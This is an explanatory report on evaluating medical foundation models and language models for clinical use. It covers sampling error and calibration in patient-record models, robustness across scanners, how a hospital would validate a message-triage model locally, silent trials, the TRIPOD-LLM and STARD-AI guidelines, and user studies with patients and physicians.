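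Some foundation models learn from coded patient records instead of ordinary text. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, for example, use Epic Cosmos, a large collection of de-identified medical events. Such a model can estimate a patient's risk of readmission as follows:

1. Software turns the patient's record into a sequence of codes for diagnoses, test results, drugs and other events, in order of time.
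2. The model, which has learned from many other records to predict the next code, assigns a probability to each possible next event.
3. The software draws one event at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the patient is readmitted or the 30 days are over.
4. It generates, say, 100 such futures and reports the share that include a readmission.

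Because the futures are random, a second run for the same patient can give a different risk. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of the reported risk as μ(1 − μ)/n, where μ is the model's underlying probability and n is the number of futures. For a 10% risk and 100 futures, the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points, so repeated runs would mostly report between 4% and 16%. Reducing the error to 1 point would take 900 futures.

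Sampling works worst for rare events. Suppose a condition affects one patient in 10,000, and a particular patient has ten times that risk. The chance that none of 100 sampled futures includes the condition is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so the software would usually report zero risk for this patient, just as it would for an average one. Solo and colleagues give aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, as an example of a condition where even a small difference in risk can change what a doctor does. Generating more futures takes a lot of computing. Reproducing an earlier paper's method took them more than 1,500 hours on A100 graphics processors.

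Solo and colleagues reduce this computation by using the probabilities the model computes at each step. Their REACH method prevents the event from occurring in a simulated future, records the event's probability pₜ at every step, and calculates the risk as 1 − Π(1 − pₜ). If the event has a 1%, 2% and 1% chance at three successive steps, that future contributes a risk of about 4% instead of zero. REACH and a related method, SCOPE, matched the accuracy of 100 ordinary futures on 11 outcomes while generating 2.5 to 3.4 times less data in the median case, and over 80 times less for the rarest outcomes.

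These methods estimate the model's probability more precisely, but they cannot show whether that probability is right. If the model's probability for a patient is 30% and the true risk is 10%, a million simulated futures will still give an estimate very close to 30%.

Developers also have to decide what to do with simulated patient records that end too early. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) describes a model that generates 50 simulated records per patient. The software discards and replaces any that end before the prediction period is over. This is harmless only if the discarded records resemble the rest. If very ill patients' simulated records tend to end early, discarding them could make the reported risk too low.

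### Stanford's warning about simulated timelines

Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (January 2026) warns against treating the output of such models as predictions. Its contributors, Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah, describe the models as simulators that generate plausible patient timelines from historical patterns. If 60 of 100 timelines include a readmission, the software reports a 60% risk, but the actual readmission rate among such patients may differ. Doctors who assume the two match could overtreat some patients and miss others.

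Conventional risk models and timeline models both learn from historical patterns, but they are trained differently. Developers fit a conventional readmission model directly to known readmissions, which keeps its average prediction close to the average rate in the training data. They train a timeline model to predict the next event, and small errors can build up over the hundreds of events in a simulated month.

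Bedi and colleagues propose that developers report five things:

- performance on rare and common events separately
- calibration
- how often the model fails to complete a timeline
- whether predictions depend on administrative shortcuts, such as discharge codes, instead of the patient's condition
- results on clearly different patient populations, without retraining

They judge that current record models are about where language models were between GPT-2 and GPT-3. That comparison is loose. Developers can run all five checks on past records before anyone uses the model on a patient.

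### What MedJev adds on calibration and local data

Lee and colleagues tested MedJev, a general model, in October 2026. It reads a text version of the patient's record and a question, then gives a probability in a single step, without generating timelines. Its predictions therefore have no sampling error, but it overstated the risk of death twelvefold. Poor calibration is thus a danger for zero-shot predictions in general, and generating more timelines would not fix it.

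The researchers compared zero-shot use with two ways of using local data. One was to train a separate model, such as XGBoost. The other was Platt scaling, which leaves the foundation model unchanged and adjusts its output with two numbers, a and b, fitted on labelled local cases. The new probability is σ(a × logit(p) + b), where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)) and σ is its inverse. With a = 1 and b = −2.8, for example, a risk of 31% becomes about 3% and a risk of 80% becomes about 20%, but the order of the patients by risk stays the same.

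| Outcome | AUROC, MedJev zero-shot | AUROC, XGBoost | Calibration error, zero-shot | Calibration error, recalibrated | Labels a trained model needed to match MedJev's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.926 | 0.902 | 28.6 points | 0.7 points | Not matched with 1,000 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.671 | 0.684 | 27.2 points | 2.4 points | About 1,000 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 0.688 | 0.719 | 19.1 points | 2.7 points | About 200 |
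| Admission, predicted at triage | 0.745 | 0.809 | 14.7 points | 4.1 points | About 200 |
| Admission, predicted after 2 hours | 0.742 | 0.824 | 8 points | 5 points | About 100 |

Recalibration improved the probabilities for every outcome. With 200 labelled cases, the calibration error was between 1.4 and 6.4 points. But recalibration helps only if the model already ranks patients well by risk. If a hospital gave every patient the average 2.6% risk of death, its calibration error would be close to zero, but it would not know which patients were in danger.

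The comparison probably understates how well locally trained models can perform. The database had more than 265,000 admissions available for training models to predict death, but the trained models used at most 1,000 of them. MedJev's AUROC for death was also too close to XGBoost's to establish that MedJev was better. A large hospital with years of labelled records might get better results on all five outcomes from a trained model.

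The study did not test MedJev at a new hospital either. Lee and colleagues adapted the model on clinical notes from the Boston database that also supplied the test patients. Discharge notes often record how a hospital stay ended, so notes from test patients could have revealed some outcomes. Such leakage is unlikely to explain most of the result, because the unadapted Qwen3.5-9B already ranked patients by risk of death with an AUROC of 0.899.

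### Scanners, rare diseases and under-represented patients

*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found that 31.4% had no robustness assessment, meaning no test of whether they keep working when conditions change. Another 33.3% relied on consistent performance across several datasets, which is weak evidence if nobody knows how the datasets differ. Only 9.8% had results on data from external sites. These figures cover only what developers reported, so some of the untested models may be robust, but a hospital cannot tell which.

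Scanners from different manufacturers can show the same lung with different contrast, sharpness or noise. These differences change the vector that an image-text model computes for the image, and therefore its similarity to every label. A threshold that worked on one scanner may flag too many or too few patients on another. A software update to the scanner could have the same effect.

Acquisition protocols, the rules for how staff take an image, can also mislead a model. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed, from the front, while other patients stand with their backs to the machine. A model can learn to treat the view as a sign of disease. In the swap test by Lotfinia and colleagues, answers from systems that used images followed the correct label less closely when the replacement X-ray had the same view as the original. The questions in that comparison were not all the same, so the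 result only weakly suggests that some answers depended on the view.

Purpose-built models also have weaknesses. The trained classifier reported the finding in 76.6% of cases when given random noise instead of an X-ray, and in 84.0% when given a photograph of a cat. The vision-language models that used images never answered yes to either. Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer, which is the right response because a "no" could falsely reassure a doctor when the wrong file has been uploaded.

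Models trained on patient records have similar problems when hospitals order tests and code diagnoses differently. If doctors at one hospital measure lactate only in very ill patients, a model trained there may associate any lactate test with danger. It would then overestimate the risk for many patients at a hospital that measures lactate routinely.

A rare disease gives a model few examples to learn from and also lowers its positive predictive value. At 90% sensitivity and specificity, that value is 50% if the disease affects 10% of those scanned, but only about 8% if it affects 1%. A model that performs well in a specialist clinic can therefore be of little use for screening, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

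Average results can hide poor performance in a small group. If sensitivity is 90% for 95% of the patients with a disease and 60% for the remaining 5%, overall sensitivity is still 88.5%. More training data may not help if it comes from the same kinds of patients. TranSpread's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* (2026), which summarises a review by researchers in Beijing, notes that millions of image patches may come from far fewer patients.

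Since no hospital can test every possible change, Xian and colleagues recommend listing the conditions most likely to matter for each task. For a tool that drafts MRI reports, their list includes scanners from the four largest manufacturers, different contrast settings, common image faults, and pictures that are not MRI scans. They also specify when the tool may refuse to answer, such as when image quality is too low.

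### When to adapt a model with local data

Recalibration is the better choice whenever staff will act on a probability and the hospital can collect labelled cases. It requires few resources and does not change the model. This applies to images as well as records. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (November 2026) reported tests of five open models on seven radiology tasks and concluded that their probabilities need local calibration before they can be used in decisions. A correction made for one task may not work for another. When Lee and colleagues applied a correction fitted on exam questions to diagnostic cases, the calibration error rose from 7.1 to 11.2 points.

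A locally trained model is worth trying when the outcome depends on how the hospital works. XGBoost matched MedJev at predicting admission from the emergency department after training on 100 to 200 labelled cases, and most hospitals already record who was admitted. Such a model is also much smaller and easier to inspect. A recalibrated zero-shot model may be the better starting point for predicting deaths in hospital, because MedJev ranked patients well on that outcome and a small sample contains few deaths.

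For images, the choice between a specialised and a general model depends on how varied the work is. A hospital that wants to detect one type of fracture on two scanners has good reason to buy or fine-tune a specialised model. A general model may be better for checking the quality of many kinds of scans, because the fine-tuned models in the alignment study did poorly in unfamiliar settings.

A small local dataset cannot fix every problem with a model. Recalibration will not help if the model ranks patients badly or does not use the image. If a disease turns up twice a year, the hospital will not have enough cases to adapt the model to that disease or test it. The hospital could share data with other hospitals, or limit the model to tasks where a specialist already reads every scan.

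## Testing the model on the hospital's own patients

A hospital cannot determine a model's error rate on its own patients from a benchmark score or another hospital's results. In local validation, the hospital writes down the intended use and the errors it cannot accept, freezes the model version and prompt, and draws consecutive cases from its own records. Clinicians determine the right answers without seeing the model's. The hospital sets its acceptance limits before anyone looks at the results, and runs the test once.

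Suppose a hospital receives 300 portal messages from patients a day, and about 2% of them, or six, need a same-day call from a clinician. Nurses read the messages in order of arrival, so an urgent one can wait until the next morning. The hospital wants a general language model to read each message together with the patient's medication list, estimate the probability that the message is urgent, and write a one-sentence summary. Nurses would open the flagged messages first. Testing the model on the hospital's own patients would not replace any authorization that device law requires.

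### Intended use and a frozen version

The hospital limits the intended use to messages from adults to its primary care clinics, in English or Spanish. A nurse still reads every message by the end of the next working day. The hospital then ranks the possible errors by harm. Failing to flag a message about chest pain or suicidal thoughts is unacceptable, while an unnecessary flag on a repeat prescription request takes up about a minute of a nurse's time.

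Ke, Jin and colleagues (2024) made a similar distinction in *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)*, a test of a chatbot that advises staff at a Singapore hospital on preparing patients for surgery. They called an answer a "deviation" if it departed from guidelines without endangering the patient, and a "hallucination" if it could cause harm.

Staff write the prompt and choose the threshold using a few hundred older messages, which they keep out of the test. They ask the model for a probability so that they can set the threshold themselves. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* compared commercial language models on 288 emergency visits, some with a missed chance to make a diagnosis. The models distinguished the two kinds of visit about equally well, but their yes-or-no answers reflected different thresholds.

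The hospital then records the exact model identifier, the prompt, the settings, the record fields it sends to the model and the rule for handling unusable answers. Some hospitals cannot keep all of these fixed. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch academic hospital tested a GPT-4o tool built into its record system. The record vendor chose and maintained the model, and the researchers could not configure or replace it. A hospital in that position can at least record the test date and negotiate a contract that requires notice of any change.

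### Drawing the cases and determining the right answers

The test set should contain every eligible message from a fixed start date until the hospital has enough. When staff pick the cases, they tend to choose clear ones and usually include too many urgent ones.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on the share of messages that are urgent. Suppose the system has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a test set of 1,000 messages, half of them urgent, it would correctly flag 475 and wrongly flag 50, so about 90% of its flags would be right. In 1,000 consecutive messages, only 20 of them urgent, it would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag 98, so about 16% of its flags would be right. Nurses would open about six flagged messages for each urgent one. They may accept that, since they have to read every message anyway, but they should hear about it before launch.

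Excluding unusable answers can make a system look better than it is. In Thessaloniki, DeepSeek v3.1 agreed most closely with physicians on triage levels, but Nedos and colleagues had excluded more answers from it than from any other model. In the message test, an unusable answer to an urgent message should count as a miss unless the system automatically passes the message to a nurse.

For the reference standard, two clinicians read each message with the patient's record and decide independently whether it needed a call that day. A third settles disagreements. None of them sees the model's answer, because it might sway their judgement. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* describes this kind of blinding in a study of consecutive patients admitted to a Shenzhen hospital over a year. Three intensive care specialists set the correct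 diagnoses without seeing the models' answers, and the statisticians did not know which answers were right until the dataset was final.

Using nurses' decisions at the time as the standard would take less work, but it has the same weakness as the Thessaloniki standard. Later events are also an imperfect standard, because if a nurse's prompt call prevented an emergency visit, the record would contain no emergency.

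### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the test includes 60 urgent messages and the system flags 57 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 98%, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. This interval uses Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. Even if the system missed none of the 60, the true miss rate could be close to 5%. Dividing three by the number of urgent messages gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

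If 2% of messages are urgent, the hospital needs about 3,000 messages to find 60 urgent ones. The number of urgent messages in a sample varies by chance, so the hospital should plan for about 3,500 messages to be 90% sure of finding at least 60.

| Urgent messages in the test | 95% interval if the system flags 95% of them | Highest plausible miss rate if it misses none | Messages needed at 2% prevalence |
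|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76% to 99% | 14% | 1,000 |
| 60 | 86% to 98% | 5% | 3,000 |
| 200 | 91% to 97% | 1.5% | 10,000 |
| 600 | 93% to 96% | 0.5% | 30,000 |

Specificity is much easier to measure precisely. The same 3,000 messages include 2,940 that are not urgent, so a specificity of 90% would have a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Five messages from one patient about the same rash provide less information than five messages from different patients.

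A hospital that checks only some of the answers to save work may overestimate the system's sensitivity. In the example, the system flags 351 of the 3,000 messages and misses three urgent ones among the other 2,649. If clinicians review every flagged message but only a random 500 of the rest, there is a 53% chance that those 500 include none of the three misses. The measured sensitivity would then be 100%.

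Accuracy estimates are less reliable when the checked cases are not a random sample. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a 2026 study of a tool that helped decide which surgical patients other physicians should help manage. Hospital staff used it on 6,193 cases, but physicians gave feedback on only 17% of them. The reported sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 74% come from that subset, and the physicians knew what the tool had recommended.

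### Acceptance limits and a single test

The limits should depend on how well the hospital does now. If nurses reach 70% of urgent messages on the day they arrive, a system that flags 90% could be an improvement. A hospital that already reaches nearly all of them has less to gain and should set stricter limits.

Suppose the hospital requires the lower end of the interval for sensitivity to be at least 85% and the system to raise no more than 40 flags a day on average. The system would just pass if it flagged 57 of 60 urgent messages, but would fail if it flagged 56, because the lower end would drop to 84%. A system whose true sensitivity is 95% would pass only about 65% of the time, so the hospital might want to test on more than 60 urgent messages to reduce the chance of rejecting a good system.

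The hospital should also require the system to flag every message about the emergencies the hospital has listed. But if only eight such messages turn up, a system that flags all of them could still have a true miss rate of about 31%. Clinicians can therefore write a few hundred extra messages about chest pain, suicidal thoughts and other rare dangers, and report the system's results on these separately.

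Repeated testing weakens the limits because it gives a system more chances to pass by luck. A system with a true sensitivity of 90% has about a 14% chance of flagging at least 57 of 60 urgent messages. If the hospital tested it on five fresh samples and accepted any pass, the chance would rise to about 52%. Reusing the same messages is also a problem because staff can adjust the prompt to fit them. If the system fails, the hospital should find out why, change it and test the new version on new messages, preferably a larger sample. The hospital should also report the failed attempt.

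### Calibration, subgroups and stability

The simplest check of calibration is to compare totals. If the model's probabilities for 3,000 messages add up to 180 but only 60 are urgent, it overstates the risk threefold on average. The hospital can also group messages by probability and count how many in each group were urgent. But with only 60 urgent messages, most groups would contain too few of them for a reliable estimate.

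A hospital can estimate the two numbers used in Platt scaling, a and b, from fewer test cases. If the model is well calibrated, a is close to 1 and b close to 0. If a is well below 1, the model's probabilities are too extreme. A hospital that uses these numbers to correct the probabilities needs a separate set of messages to check the correction.

Any claim about a subgroup needs its own sample. If 10% of the messages are in Spanish and equally likely to be urgent, the 3,000 messages contain only about six urgent ones in Spanish. Finding 60 would take about 30,000 messages. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 95% in English to 85% in Spanish, the hospital would need about 140 urgent messages in each language. At 2% prevalence, that means 7,000 Spanish messages, or about 70,000 overall. Collecting extra Spanish messages makes the comparison more practical, as long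 as the hospital reports results for the two languages separately.

Results from a small subgroup can make a model look more accurate than it is. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that reads kidney ultrasounds to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. They reported a sensitivity of 100% for girls, with an interval from 100% to 100%. But the test included only six obstructed kidneys from girls, so the true miss rate could have been as high as 39%.

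The test suggested earlier for Section 1557, which changes only the patient's stated race or sex, needs far fewer cases because each message is compared with an altered copy of itself. However, it does not measure accuracy within the group, and its results can be inconclusive. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases, each under 16 sets of conditions. Race and sex had no significant effect on the 960 answers, but the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out differences that would matter to patients.

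The same study found that when the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms, the tool's advice in borderline cases changed much more often, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, interval 3.7 to 36.6). The hospital can test for this by adding "my husband thinks it's nothing" to urgent messages. It should also try spelling mistakes, abbreviations and rewording that keeps the meaning. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) lists consistent answers to equivalent questions, as well as accuracy, among the requirements for clinical use.

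To measure random variation, the hospital can run the urgent messages and a sample of the others five times each and count how often the flag changes. Consistent answers can still be wrong. In *Automated identification of incidental hepatic steatosis on Emergency Department imaging*, three older OpenAI models each made ten passes through 200 patients' scan reports, looking for signs of fatty liver. Agreement between runs was nearly perfect, but 3.8% of GPT-3.5's answers were wrong. If the live system will run each message three times and take the majority answer, the main test should do the same.

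Missing data need a separate check because information is rarely missing at random. In Thessaloniki, staff mostly skipped vital signs for patients who were clearly not very ill, so a missing blood pressure was a sign of low risk. In another hospital, a missing reading might mean the monitor was disconnected. The hospital can remove the medication list from some messages where the right answer depends on it, and see whether the system asks for it, guesses, or treats the patient as taking nothing. The Singapore chatbot correctly asked for more information in the two cases where staff entered a heading without any patient details.

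### Grading free text

The one-sentence summaries have no single right answer, so clinicians need a grading form. They might use it to record whether the summary contains anything false or omits anything that would change how soon a nurse should call, and how serious the consequences could be. Two clinicians grade each summary separately. They should also grade some summaries written by nurses, without knowing who wrote which, because human summaries contain errors too.

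*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* shows how to set up blinded grading. ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 each answered 150 questions about breathing problems twice. The researchers settled the reference answers and scoring rules beforehand. An investigator who took no part in the grading removed model names and distinctive formatting, and the reviewers received the answers in random order.

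Simple agreement between graders can be misleading. If two clinicians each pass 95% of summaries at random, they will agree about 90% of the time. The hospital should therefore report kappa, which corrects for chance, and look closely at the summaries the clinicians disagreed on.

If the hospital uses a model to grade summaries, it can compare the model's scores with those physicians have already given to summaries of real patient records, as *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* describes. The comparison needs enough bad summaries, for the same reason that the main test needs enough urgent messages. If only 2% of the summaries were bad, a grader that passed every summary would still agree with the physicians on 98% of them.

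Even a fairly good grader can distort the error rate. Suppose 2% of summaries contain a serious error, and the grader catches 80% of those but also rejects 5% of the good ones. It would reject 6.5% of all summaries, more than three times the true rate. The hospital can correct for this if it knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity:

true error rate = (share rejected + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

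Here that gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02. The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it, and it does not identify which summaries are bad. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* recommends reporting the grader's model, prompt, validation data and common errors. If the grader will later screen summaries in live use, the review suggests running it silently first.

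### Silent trials

In a silent trial of the message system, the hospital would connect the model to the live inbox and store its flags where nurses cannot see them. This tests the system on the information available when each message arrives, such as a medication list that nobody has updated yet, whereas old records include what the hospital learned later. The hospital would also learn whether the data connection works, how long answers take and how many flags nurses would get on a busy Monday.

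Kwong and colleagues found a failure of this kind at a children's hospital in Toronto. Their kidney model was trained for the task, but a general model could fail in the same way. The kidney model's AUROC was 0.90 on earlier images. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, it fell to 0.50, no better than chance, because the model classed every kidney as obstructed. The main cause was that the model had learned from JPEG files, while the new images were PNG files. Converting the new images raised the AUROC to 0.85. The infants were also younger than before, but adjusting for age barely helped. The researchers then retrained the model with the new cases, and it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

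#### A sepsis alert in San Diego

Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues ran a silent trial at two emergency departments in San Diego (*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, 2025). An existing model, COMPOSER, gave each patient an hourly risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the score was uncertain, Mixtral 8x7B, a general language model, searched the notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. A separate calculation used these signs to rank the possible diagnoses, and the system then sent or withheld an alert.

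The analysis covered 754 visits between 1 May and 15 June 2024, and about 18% of the patients had sepsis. The combined system had a sensitivity of 70.8% and a positive predictive value of 58.2%. COMPOSER alone had the same sensitivity but a positive predictive value of 25.1%, so adding the language model removed many false alarms. The results were close to those on earlier records, even though some notes were incomplete when the model read them.

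These numbers apply only to patients whose COMPOSER score passed 0.5 at least once, so a septic patient who never reached that score did not count as a miss. The scoring was also generous. An alert counted as correct if sepsis was among the five most likely diagnoses, but as a false alarm only if sepsis ranked first. Nurses might therefore see more false alarms than the paper reports. The results also don't show that Mixtral can detect sepsis by itself. When the researchers simply asked it whether patients with uncertain scores had sepsis, the system's sensitivity on past records was only 34.4%.

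#### A surgical chatbot in Singapore

Ke and colleagues tested a system closer to ordinary zero-shot use. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model) and gave it the text of 35 local protocols. Five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions as usual before putting their questions to the chatbot. It answered 78 of 80 questions correctly (97.5%, with an interval of about 91% to 99%). The researchers ran the questions twice more, and the chatbot answered 75 of them correctly all three times.

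The chatbot got one question wrong in every run, advising that the diabetes drug empagliflozin be stopped one day before surgery instead of three. The protocol gave the correct rule for the drug's family but named only a related drug, dapagliflozin. After adding empagliflozin to the protocol, the researchers reported 97.9% accuracy over 240 answers and concluded that this was significantly better than 95%. But the 240 answers came from the same 80 questions, including the one that had prompted the change. The trial was useful for finding a gap in the protocol, but measuring the revised system's accuracy would require new questions.

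The staff also chose which questions to ask, and seeing the answers may have affected their later decisions. A stricter silent trial would have run the chatbot on every patient and hidden its answers until the end.

#### How long to run one

A silent trial should last long enough to collect the planned number of positive cases and to cover the ordinary changes in the hospital's work. At 300 messages a day, the hospital would collect 3,000 in ten days but might miss the monthly change of junior staff or a holiday weekend. A month or two would be more informative. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run of a trained model on 1,052 admissions, with results for each month. Monthly results can show whether performance is drifting, although a month with few positive cases will give a noisy figure.

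The hospital also needs a rule for emergencies. If the model's hidden output flags a message about suicidal thoughts and no nurse has opened it, leaving the message unread for the sake of the trial would be hard to justify. A clinician outside the care team could review the most serious flags and step in where necessary. The hospital should count these cases, because the trial is no longer fully silent for those patients.

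#### What a silent trial cannot show

Nobody acts on the output in a silent trial, so it cannot show whether patients would do better, or whether nurses would respond to the flags, ignore them after too many false alarms, or stop worrying about unflagged messages. At most, it can measure something closely related to the outcome, as *AI as an intervention* recommends, such as how many hours earlier a nurse could have opened each urgent message.

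Usual care also affects the reference standard. In San Diego, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a blood culture and given at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. An infection that both the doctors and the system overlooked would therefore not count as a miss. When two physicians reviewed 50 false alarms, they agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so some of those alerts might have been useful.

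There is no standard method for silent trials yet. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies published from 2015 to 2025. Their terms and methods varied widely, and there were no formal guidelines. For instance, *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* uses "shadow-mode" for a test on 493 past admissions, which could not reveal a broken live connection. A hospital should ask what a supplier means by "shadow-mode". CANAIRI, an international research collaboration, is preparing guidance. Its lead, Melissa McCradden, told mivision that she would like silent trials to become mandatory.

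### What TRIPOD-LLM and STARD-AI require

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose. A hospital can use them to plan its own test and to question a supplier's report, but the guidelines do not set a minimum sensitivity or sample size.

Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, provide a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study. Researchers should report:

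- the model's name, version and last training date, and the date of the test if the model is closed
- the prompt, how they developed it and which data they used to do so
- settings such as temperature, which controls how much the answers vary
- how they handled missing data
- who graded the answers, with what instructions, and how far the graders agreed
- who will use the system, and how much human oversight it will have

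Gallifant and colleagues also warn that automated scores based on word overlap may not detect invented or omitted facts. For the message system, a summary that said "no chest pain" instead of "chest pain" would share nearly all its words with the correct one.

STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, developed it with more than 240 people and added or changed 18 items in an earlier checklist. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40 items. Researchers should state whether the cases were consecutive, random or chosen for convenience, and whether the people who set the reference standard could see the AI's results. They should explain the sample size and say which thresholds they fixed in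 advance. They should also report a table of results against the reference standard, confidence intervals, any analysis of fairness, and how they handled unclear results.

The message test would use both guidelines, since TRIPOD-LLM covers the prompt and the summaries, and STARD-AI covers the accuracy of the flags. Neither guarantees a good study. In one completed STARD-AI checklist, the entries for sample size and fairness are blank. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked kidney medicine studies against TRIPOD-LLM and found that few addressed fairness and many left out details of the prompts and data that a hospital would need to repeat the study on its own patients.

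### Whether small hospitals can afford this

If two clinicians each spend a minute on each of 3,000 messages, the reading alone takes 100 hours of clinician time. A large hospital can probably manage that. A clinic that gets 30 messages a day would need more than three months just to collect them, and by then the supplier might have changed the model.

Clinics with too few urgent messages to test a model alone can pool their data. Ten clinics that each contributed 300 messages would have about 60 urgent ones in total. They would all have to use the same model, prompt and threshold, since otherwise they would be testing different systems. They would also have to agree on what counts as urgent. The pooled result could still hide a problem at one clinic, because each would contribute only about six urgent messages.

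A shared testing service, run by a regional health authority or a university hospital, could also train graders, keep its test messages secret and repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model. It should be independent of the supplier, or at least publish its methods and failures. Its result would apply only to the configured system it tested, so if a clinic added its own instructions to the prompt, the service would have to test that version too.

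Each clinic would still have to check its own connection and test the system on its own patients, but this takes much less work. If the shared test found that the system flags about 12% of messages, a clinic could run it silently on its next 300 messages and expect about 35 flags, normally between roughly 24 and 46. Ninety flags would suggest a different mix of patients or a fault in the data. A failure like the one in Toronto, where the model flagged every case, would be obvious within the first 20 messages. Counting flags requires no labeling, although a clinician should read the flagged messages and a sample of the rest.

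This check would not detect a moderate fall in sensitivity, say from 95% to 85%. The clinic would have to rely on the shared test for that, so it needs good reason to think its patients resemble those in the test. A clinic that serves mainly elderly patients or speakers of another language may not have such a reason. It could ask the service to collect more messages from patients like its own, and have nurses read messages in the usual order until then.

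## How people perform with the model on simulated cases

Unlike local tests and silent trials, user studies include the people who will act on the system's output. The cases are usually simulated so that a wrong answer harms nobody.

The user's accuracy depends on how often the conversation produces the right advice (m), how often the user accepts right advice (a), and how often the user gets the answer right without it (r):

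user's accuracy = m × a + (1 − m) × r

A benchmark measures something close to m, but with all the facts supplied. In use, m falls if people leave out symptoms or ask a poor question. A more accurate model is also harder for a person to improve on, because it makes fewer mistakes to correct. If m is still 95% in use, a user who rejects one in ten of the right answers loses 9.5 percentage points, while correcting all the model's mistakes would gain only 5.

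### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that Raman and colleagues later analysed. Between August and October 2024, Bean's team randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

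Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that included some irrelevant details, and each participant worked through up to two of them. For each scenario, participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group supplied 600 answers. The models also received the scenarios directly.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, alone |
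|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The scoring of conditions was fairly lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition.

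The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out where the information went missing. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out facts that the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got advice to seek emergency care.

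The larger loss came after the model had answered. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, so participants carried at most about half of these correct suggestions into their answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were only slightly better than the models at separating good suggestions from bad ones. By these counts, about 26 percentage points were lost during the conversation and about 34 afterwards, close to the split Raman and colleagues estimated.

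Satisfaction surveys are unlikely to reveal this problem. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in the style of patients. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The groups were small and the laypeople were young, but a hospital should be wary of choosing a patient chatbot by how much patients like it.

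### Physicians with GPT-4

An early trial also found that a strong model helped physicians little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The cases came from real patients and were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

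The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but in only three runs through the six cases and with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand.

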